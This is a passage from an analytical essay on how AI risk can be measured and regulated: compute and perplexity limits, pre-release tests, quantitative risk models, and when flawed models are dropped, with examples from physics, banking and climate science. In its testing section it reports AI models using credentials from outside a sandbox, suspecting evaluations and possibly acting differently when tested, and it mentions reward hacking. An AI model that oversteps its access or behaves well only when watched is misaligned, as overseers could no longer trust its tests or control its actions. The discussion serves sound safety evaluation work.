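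If Nesov is right, the threshold still identifies the right companies, because Anthropic's largest models would qualify it as a frontier developer, but it is failing to identify individual AIs. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use so much of it to run experiments and produce training data. A threshold based on a company's total computing power would therefore be harder to avoid, though regulators would learn nothing from it about any particular AI.

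### Text prediction as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a different proxy. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of

−ln(probability it gave to the token that actually came next)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower perplexity means better prediction. If the model always gave the right token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

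On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on this measure and suggested that AI companies agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements". The companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet some concrete milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called more broadly for agreed limits on superhuman AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

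overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. The logarithm of perplexity, which is just the loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and an AI at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

The measure has a clear advantage over counting operations, because a better algorithm lets a company reach the same loss with less computation. A limit on loss would still work after a limit on computation had become easy to avoid. Loss also keeps falling after an AI has reached the top score on ordinary tests, and developers can measure it before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for doing tasks well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called the measure an excellent research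 tool and published Anthropic's own figures in return, but had three objections to using it as a limit.

The first was that loss doesn't measure what an AI learns in that second stage. The table gives some of Kaplan's evidence, as reported by 凤凰网. The ability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
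| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. This counts heavily against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness and suggested combining loss with other measurements.

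Kaplan's second objection was that companies could easily make the number look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would lose almost no revenue by doing this. To get a low score on a test of finished abilities, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a cruder example. An AI that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to a letter that does occur. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might not agree on whether a subtler change counted as cheating.

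Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be more dangerous. One badly designed reward can teach an AI to chase scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the largest had the least misaligned behaviour, with a score of 2.67 against 3.19 for the smallest. Kaplan accepted that this evidence was preliminary, and it covers only four models. The largest was also the most aware of being tested, which could have improved its score. But a limit could make AIs easier to monitor, because OpenAI has found that those with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning.

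It is also unclear where to set a limit. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The blog adds that scores depend on how a company divides text into tokens and which text it uses, so companies can't yet compare their numbers. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the formula for unsound arguments, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it. The blog expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on.

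Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, although they think other ways of slowing AI would be better. They would slow down now for several reasons, including poor security and poor control over AI, so they don't need to know exactly which loss is dangerous. Their main worry is that companies would keep improving their algorithms without using them, and could then catch up very quickly if the limit ended or someone broke it. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. That seems better than any single measure because a company would find it harder to distort them all, though someone would still have to decide what to do when the measures conflict.

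### Tests before release

Testing the finished AI avoids some of these problems, but a test is a model too, because it stands in for what will happen once the public has access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, with or without an AI's help. The difference in success rates between the two groups is supposed to show how much the AI would help a real attacker.

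Small trials leave a lot of room for error. Suppose that 5 of 50 novices succeed without the AI and 10 of 50 succeed with it. The AI seems to have doubled the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 24. The company can't tell from this whether its AI is useless to attackers or very dangerous. Recruiting more novices would narrow the interval, but it would not correct structural errors, such as using volunteers who are less patient than real attackers or leaving out of the simulation the step that stops most real attackers.

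Unlike a reactor, an AI may notice that it is being tested. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Some of the evidence, reported by Help Net Security, came from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. The AI used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. But it also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that a pre-release version had considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

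Suppose an AI behaves perfectly in 1,000 tests. If its behaviour in tests is typical, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. But if it suspected it was being tested in 960 of them, and it behaves differently when it suspects this, only the other 40 are evidence about ordinary use. Forty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent. Even 7 per cent may be too low, because the 40 scenarios that aroused no suspicion may have been the ones that gave the AI the least reason to misbehave.

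None of this shows that Mythos 5.2 behaved well only because it suspected a test. An AI can wonder whether it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would have, and the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent may be mostly real improvement. Running more of the same tests can't settle this. Researchers would have to make the tests more realistic, or change the AI's suspicion directly and see whether its behaviour changes too.

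### Putting numbers on the risk from AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, adapts the method that Rasmussen's team used for reactors. Assessors trace how an AI's abilities could lead to harm. They put the likelihood and severity of each path into broad bands, which are less likely than exact figures to overstate what is known. They also record their evidence and assumptions.

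Barrett, Murray and colleagues went further in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which contains nine models of different cyberattacks. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts, and language models acting as experts, estimated each factor from an AI's scores on two hacking benchmarks. A simulation then drew many combinations of values from the estimated ranges. Barrett and colleagues say their results are very uncertain but defend publishing them because other experts can see exactly which step they disagree with.

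That is a good defence, and it resembles the one Lifland gave for publishing the AI 2027 model. But the final range can still be too narrow. Suppose someone multiplies four factors like these, each of which could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product will typically be off by a factor of about 9. If the errors all point the same way, it will be off by a factor of 81. Experts who rely on the same benchmark could easily make the same mistake. This problem has already arisen with METR's time horizons, which may mean much less in everyday work than in tests.

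The range also covers only the attacks that somebody thought to include. In the formula for unsound arguments, everything else falls under the second term, and a worst-case decision rule can't protect against an outcome that the model leaves out.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against the fatal 1986 launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The paper argues that when a choice can't be avoided, people have to work with imprecise and disputed expert estimates. It adds that worries about letting tiny probabilities dictate every decision don't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

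The engineers were arguing for a delay, though, and rough numbers support caution much better than they support reassurance. Suppose an estimate puts the risk of disaster at 10 per cent, and there is a one in ten chance that the argument behind it is worthless. The risk is still at least 9 per cent. If the estimate is instead one in a million, with the same chance of a worthless argument, the overall risk is more than double the estimate unless the risk would be below about one in 90,000 even if the argument were worthless. Anyone who relies on the estimate needs a separate reason to believe the risk would be that low.

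## When should a flawed model be dropped?

In 1979, American nuclear regulators disowned the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of overall risk, though they had no better one to replace it. According to one of the best-known accounts of how science works, scientists never give up a theory until they have a better one.

### Must a successor come first?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn (1962) called the theory and methods that a scientific field shares a "paradigm". He held that scientists may lose faith in a paradigm when evidence goes against it, but that they reject it only when they have another to take its place. He based this partly on history and partly on the argument that scientists work on the puzzles a paradigm gives them, so anyone who abandons it without a substitute has nothing to work on and has rejected "science itself".

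That argument makes the claim hard to refute, because anyone who might be a counterexample no longer counts as a scientist. Critics also dispute the history. One argues that the claim fails for Kuhn's favourite example, the Copernican revolution, because astronomers rejected the old system before they had a new one.

Kuhn gave a good example of scientists being right to keep a theory that disagreed with observation. For sixty years after Isaac Newton first calculated how fast the Moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the Earth) should move, the theory gave only half the observed speed. A few people proposed changing Newton's law of gravity. Then in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was fine and that mathematicians had applied it wrongly. But one success doesn't show how often such patience is right, and Kuhn chose this case knowing how it ended.

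In Mercury's case, Newton's theory itself was wrong. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun was shifting slightly faster than the theory predicted. Later measurements put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers tolerated this discrepancy for 56 years, until Albert Einstein explained it with general relativity in 1915. According to Kuhn, the discrepancy made nobody seriously question Newton's theory and played no part in the crisis that led to relativity.

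The philosopher Imre Lakatos agreed that only a better theory can defeat an existing one, but in 1970 he proposed a way to tell when a theory is doing badly. Scientists can always revise a theory after a failed prediction, so he asked whether the revised theory makes new predictions. The research is progressing if it does and some of them come true, and degenerating if each revision only accounts for the latest failure.

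Newton's theory had both successful and failed repairs. In 1846 Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by assuming an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of his predicted position. He tried the same repair for Mercury, but nobody could find the extra planet. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. He had chosen this number to match Mercury's orbit, so the match was no evidence for it, and it later failed to match the Moon's orbit. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's theory gave this figure with no number to adjust. His theory also predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers confirmed in 1919.

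Lakatos's test can take decades to apply. For example, the proposed planet near Mercury looked as promising as Neptune until searches failed to find it. Lakatos set no deadline, and he allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating theory as long as they admitted the risk. Paul Feyerabend objected that, without a deadline, the test can never establish that scientists should drop a theory.

### Why planners need not wait

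Planners can stop using a model and decide some other way, an option Kuhn said scientists lack. Thompson and Smith advised charities to do this when a forecast is nearly useless.

Waiting for a better model can also do more harm in planning than in astronomy. The error in Mercury's predicted orbit takes more than 8,000 years to reach one degree, and it harmed nobody while astronomers waited for a better theory. A town that keeps a bad flood model until somebody builds a better one may flood before then.

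Researchers can go on developing a model after planners have stopped relying on it. The nuclear regulators kept the Reactor Safety Study's method, and DeepMind's researchers kept sparse autoencoders for exploratory work. Kuhn's reason for waiting is about research, so it doesn't apply to a planner who has to choose how high to build a dyke.

Whatever replaces a flawed model could still be worse. Before withdrawing a model, people should therefore decide what they will use instead, such as a baseline, a wider safety margin or an expert's judgement, and compare the two.

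### How a wrong model survives its rivals

Even someone who is willing to switch may keep a wrong model forever. The economist Cuimin Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, worked out when this can happen. In the basic version, a person has a current model and one rival, and repeats these steps:

1. She uses the current model to estimate whatever she doesn't know, then takes the action that looks best according to it.
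2. She observes the result.
3. She calculates how well each model explains everything she has seen so far:

λ = probability of the data under the rival / probability of the data under the current model

She switches if λ is greater than a threshold α. The threshold is above 1, so a slight advantage isn't enough. If a model has several possible parameter values, its probability for the data is an average over them, weighted by her starting beliefs. A model that spreads probability over many possibilities therefore assigns less to the one that occurs.

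One of Ba's examples is an overconfident worker. The worker's output depends on effort, ability and how well effort pays off in that job:

output = (effort + ability) × return + noise

Suppose a worker's average output is (effort + ability) × return, and the worker wants to maximize output minus half the square of effort. The worker's true ability is 1 and the true return is 2, but the worker is sure of having an ability of 3 and tries to learn the return from output. With an effort of 1, average output is (1 + 1) × 2 = 4. The worker explains this as (1 + 3) × 1 and concludes that the return is only 1. If the return really were 1, an effort of 1 would be the best choice, so the worker keeps choosing it.

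The worker's model is now wrong about both ability and the return, but it predicts the average output perfectly. If a colleague suggests the correct model, the worker can't tell from the output that it is better, because it also predicts 4. An effort of 2 would distinguish the two models, since the worker's model predicts 5 and the true average is 6. The worker would also be better off, with 4 instead of 3.5 after the cost of effort, but has no reason to try it under the current model.

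Ba proves that a wrong model can survive every possible rival, including a correct one, if and only if it has a resting point where its user has some chance of settling for good. At a resting point, the actions that look best under the model lead to exactly the results it predicts. "Survive" means only that the user may keep the model forever from some starting belief, which must already lean towards the resting point. With a threshold of 20, the user must give the parameter values that fit there a probability of at least 5 per cent, and with a threshold of 1.25, at least 80 per cent. Ba concludes that anyone who wants to change a person's mind should propose the better model early.

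Extreme pessimism lasts longer than extreme optimism. A very pessimistic investor stays out of the stock market and never sees the returns that would prove the pessimism wrong, while a very optimistic one invests and learns from the results. AI timeline models mostly avoid this problem, because a forecaster's plans have almost no effect on METR's next measurement. Models of AI risk may not, because if a company holds back an AI that its risk model predicts will cause harm, nobody will see whether the public release would have been safe.

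People can also hold on to a flawed model by limiting which alternatives they consider. In another of Ba's examples, the worker's performance reviews average 1, where the model predicts 4. The worker is willing to consider slightly different models, but only those in which the worker is at least as able as a teammate, who is in fact much better. Within that limit, the worker can match the reviews better only by assuming that both of them are less able, which makes the team's output harder to explain. No small permitted change fits better overall, so the worker can keep the model even though it fits neither the reviews nor the team's output. Forecasters who compare their curve only with variations on it could make the same mistake.

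Considering many rivals creates the opposite danger, that of dropping a true model. Suppose someone correctly believes that a die is fair, but also considers six rival models, each of which makes a different face almost certain. Whatever the first roll, one rival will have given it nearly six times the probability that the true model did, which is enough to make the person switch if the threshold is 4. More rolls would soon expose the mistake, but in Ba's version the new model leads the person to an action for which all the models make the same predictions, so the person gets no further evidence and never returns to the true model.

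The remedy is to demand more evidence when there are more rivals. If the current model is exactly right, the chance that a given rival ever passes a threshold of α is at most 1/α. With a threshold of 20, that is 5 per cent for one rival, but the chance that at least one of ten rivals passes could be up to 50 per cent. Ba shows that keeping the threshold above the number of rivals is enough to restore the main result. If someone tries ten curves on METR's data and one beats the current favourite, that is therefore only weak evidence against the favourite.

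Ba's user always acts on some model, so these results, like Kuhn's claim, don't cover dropping a model without adopting another. They also depend on comparing models with each other. Bank regulators use a rule that compares a model only with actual outcomes, so it doesn't require a rival model.

### Counting a bank's bad days

Large banks use their own models to estimate how much they could lose by trading, and regulators use the results to decide how much capital the banks must hold against losses. Each day the model gives a limit that the next day's loss should exceed only 1 per cent of the time. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. An accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

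The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank regulation, sorts models into three zones by their number of exceptions. A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and the regulator does nothing. A model with five to nine is in the amber zone, and the bank must hold more capital. A model with ten or more is in the red zone, and the regulator raises the capital requirement further or may forbid the bank to use the model.

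If the days are independent, the probability that an accurate model has exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) · 0.01ᵏ · 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from 250. The table adds up these probabilities, and does the same for models whose limits are too low. Most of the figures follow from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Days on which the loss really stays within the limit | Expected exceptions | Chance of 5 or more | Chance of 10 or more |
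|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate model) | 2.5 | 10.8% | 0.025% |
| 98% | 5 | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 87.2% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 99.5% | 80.5% |

An accurate model has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of landing in the red zone in any year, so a regulator who bans models there will rarely ban an accurate one. But a model with twice as many exceptions as it should have stays out of the red zone 97 per cent of the time. The committee concluded that no single cut-off could keep both kinds of mistake rare, so it added the amber zone.

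In the amber zone, the bank keeps its model but adds a margin for the model's error. With five exceptions in 250 days, the limit appears to cover only 98 per cent of days. If trading results follow a bell curve, multiplying the limit by about 1.13 would bring it back to 99 per cent. The committee raises the multiplier on the bank's capital by the same proportion, from 1.5 to 1.7.

The rule counts exceptions regardless of their size, so a bank that loses ten times its limit on three days stays in the green zone. Bad days also tend to cluster in a crisis, so the days aren't independent and the error rates in the table are only approximate.

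A second test checks for structural error. It compares the daily profits and losses that a trading desk's risk model can explain with those from the bank's full valuation of the same holdings. If the correlation between their rankings falls below 0.7, the model leaves out too much, and the desk must stop using it and switch to the standardised approach, a cruder calculation set by regulators. The desk must also switch if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year. A desk that failed the second test can use its model again only after it does well on that test and has an acceptable number of exceptions over the past 12 months.

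The regulators chose the fallback before any model failed, which makes it much easier to withdraw a model. They also count a day as an exception if the bank can't produce the figures, so a bank can't avoid an exception by losing them.

Countries write their own versions of these rules. The Federal Reserve (2021) described an American scale with the same boundaries but multipliers from 3 to 4. That scale may soon change. In March, the law firm Debevoise (2026) reported that American regulators had proposed a revised rule for trading risk as part of a wider reform. On December 1, Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* that the Federal Reserve expected to approve the new capital rules by the end of the year.

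For other bank models, American regulators give only general advice. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced guidance from 2011. Under the new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the advice. The regulators recommend extra analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose. If a bank urgently needs a model that nobody has checked, they suggest telling the people affected about its limitations and restricting its use or watching it more closely.

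When a model performs badly, the guidance recommends considering whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it, but does not mention withdrawing it. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so each bank has to set its own rules for some of the least understood models.

### Climate models that warmed too much

Climate scientists faced a harder choice, because some of their newest models seemed too good to drop. For decades, most estimates had put the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide between about 1.5 and 4.5°C. Then several new models gave higher figures. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a paper for a philosophy of science conference, points out that these models represented physical processes in detail and did well on many tests. Their developers thought them at least as good as the previous generation.

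Climate scientists commonly give all leading models equal weight. In this case, that would have made warming forecasts much more alarming. After further checks, the scientists gave some models less weight or none when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

Dropping a model because its answer is unwelcome would be a mistake, much like the habit Hodges mocked in combat modellers of adjusting their models until the output looked reasonable. The climate scientists had a better reason, because some of the models also did badly at reproducing past warming.

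In Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think*, the philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin explains how one team used even these models. In 2020 Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues wanted to estimate how much the planet will have warmed by the time carbon dioxide has gradually doubled. They plotted each model's estimate against the recent warming it simulated, and found that models that simulated more warming in the recent past also projected more in the future.

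Suppose four models simulate 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 degrees of recent warming, and 1.5, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0 degrees of future warming. In every model, future warming is three times recent warming. If measured recent warming was 0.6 degrees, the best estimate for the future is 1.8. The two hottest models overstate past warming and probably future warming, but they helped to establish the ratio. With only the two coolest models, there would be much less reason to trust it.

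These numbers are invented, but Tokarska's team used the real pattern to cut nearly 1°C from the top of the models' range. The method still relies on the models being right about the relationship, so the narrower range could be wrong if they all share an error in it.

### Five grounds for dropping a model

The climate scientists dropped models from one calculation and kept them in others, so the question to ask is whether to drop a model for a particular use. A model is worth using for a decision if it leads to better choices than people would make without it. It can fail to do this in at least five ways:

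1. It loses to a baseline. If "no change" or a simple trend predicts better, the model is making its users' forecasts worse.
2. Its conclusion flips within plausible inputs. If reasonable values point to opposite decisions, the choice of inputs is settling the matter.
3. Repairs only absorb failures. If every correction explains the last miss and none predicts anything new, there is little reason to expect the next forecast to be better.
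4. Its use has outgrown its tests. A good record on one task may say little about another.
5. A rival does better on the decision at hand. Doing better at something else doesn't count.

The table applies these grounds to cases in which people later learned more about the model.

| Model and use | Ground for dropping it | What people learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's theory, for the speed of the Moon's perigee before 1750 | Lost to a baseline | The theory was sound, but the calculation was wrong |
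| Newton's theory, for Mercury around 1900 | Repairs only absorbed failures | Relativity replaced it for this use, but engineers still use it for most others |
| Reactor Safety Study, for the total risk of nuclear power | Use had outgrown its tests | A reactor core partly melted two months after regulators disowned the estimate |
| The 2020 rule for choosing the size of a language model | A rival did better | Later studies confirmed the new rule's main conclusion |
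| AI 2027's April 2025 model, for the year of a superhuman coder | Conclusion flipped within plausible inputs | The two fastest of titotal's six curves failed, but growth has stayed close to the model's starting rate |

The last three cases test these grounds only weakly, because the grounds come partly from cases like them. The Moon's perigee is a better test. An astronomer before 1750 who wanted to predict its position a year ahead should have extrapolated from its observed motion instead of using Newton's theory. But the theory was right, and a physicist who gave it up because extrapolation predicted the perigee better would have made a serious mistake. Losing to a baseline is therefore enough reason to drop a model for a particular forecast, but not enough to give up the ideas behind it.

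A model must also do worse than the baseline often enough to rule out bad luck, and at the forecast range its user needs, before it is dropped. Fewer of the COVID-19 models beat the baseline one week ahead than four weeks ahead, so a health official could reasonably have dropped some models for one-week forecasts and kept them for four-week forecasts.

A flaw that flips a model's conclusion doesn't by itself justify dropping the model. titotal's curves differed so widely that people whose plans depended on the year should not have treated AI 2027's date as settled. But those who had to choose anyway could still use a best estimate, and the model's starting rate has held up. The sensible response in this case was to stop relying on the model alone.

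The weakest reason to drop a model is that its repairs only accommodate past failures, because it is often hard to tell at the time whether they do more than that. The AI 2027 forecasters gave their later model new anchors, such as coding uplift, which a critic could call patches. But that model also produced a forecast definite enough to fail within three months, which is what Lakatos wanted from a theory. If a model keeps needing patches but still beats its baseline, it makes sense to keep using it while looking for a successor.

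When people have used a model beyond what it was tested for, they can often go back to a tested use, as the nuclear regulators did. If nobody has tested the model for any use, they can at most treat it as a source of ideas.

### The cost of switching too soon

A better rival isn't always worth adopting, because changing models costs time and money. Suppose that before comparing two models, people think either is equally likely to be the better one. Switching gains G if the rival really is better, loses G if it is worse, and costs S in either case. If the evidence favours the rival by a ratio of λ, the chance that it is better is λ / (1 + λ). Switching is then worthwhile when

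λ > (G + S) / (G − S)

If switching itself loses nothing, any evidence in the rival's favour is enough. If it loses half of what the better model would gain, the evidence has to favour the rival by more than 3 to 1, and if it loses nine-tenths, by more than 19 to 1. If it loses as much as the better model would gain, or more, no evidence can justify switching. This is one reason for Ba's threshold, which might otherwise look like stubbornness.

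One drawback of dropping a model is losing its track record. Users have often learned where a familiar model goes wrong, and they know much less about a new one. The new model can also be worse in ways its builders did not expect. O'Loughlin describes climate modellers who made their treatment of clouds more realistic and found that the model then simulated temperature changes less accurately. They needed several months of tests to work out why.

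Repeated testing raises the chance of dropping a good model. If a regulator banned any model with five or more exceptions in a year, an accurate model would have a 10.8 per cent chance of being banned in the first year, but about a 68 per cent chance within ten years. If the ban required ten or more exceptions, the chance over ten years would be about 0.25 per cent. People also tend to abandon a formula after seeing it make mistakes, even when their own mistakes are larger, so a limit that feels too lenient may be about right.

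Users who make the same kind of forecast repeatedly can reduce the risk by running both models and acting on the old one until the new one has a track record. They can also write down in advance what result would make them switch, as the bank regulators did, so that nobody can excuse a failure afterwards.

For AI timelines, such a rule would need a long enough trial. From the 27 hours of November 2026, time horizons will grow in a year to 216 hours if they double every four months, but to only about 89 if they double every seven. These forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4, while the top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 times the bottom, so one measurement after a year could easily favour the wrong rate. After two years the forecasts would differ by a factor of about 6, which is easier to detect. But the tasks would then take people hundreds of hours or more, and METR already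 struggles to measure much shorter ones. A forecaster who wants to apply the rule in time would do better to use the whole series of measurements, and to choose a second measure now in case time horizons become unusable.
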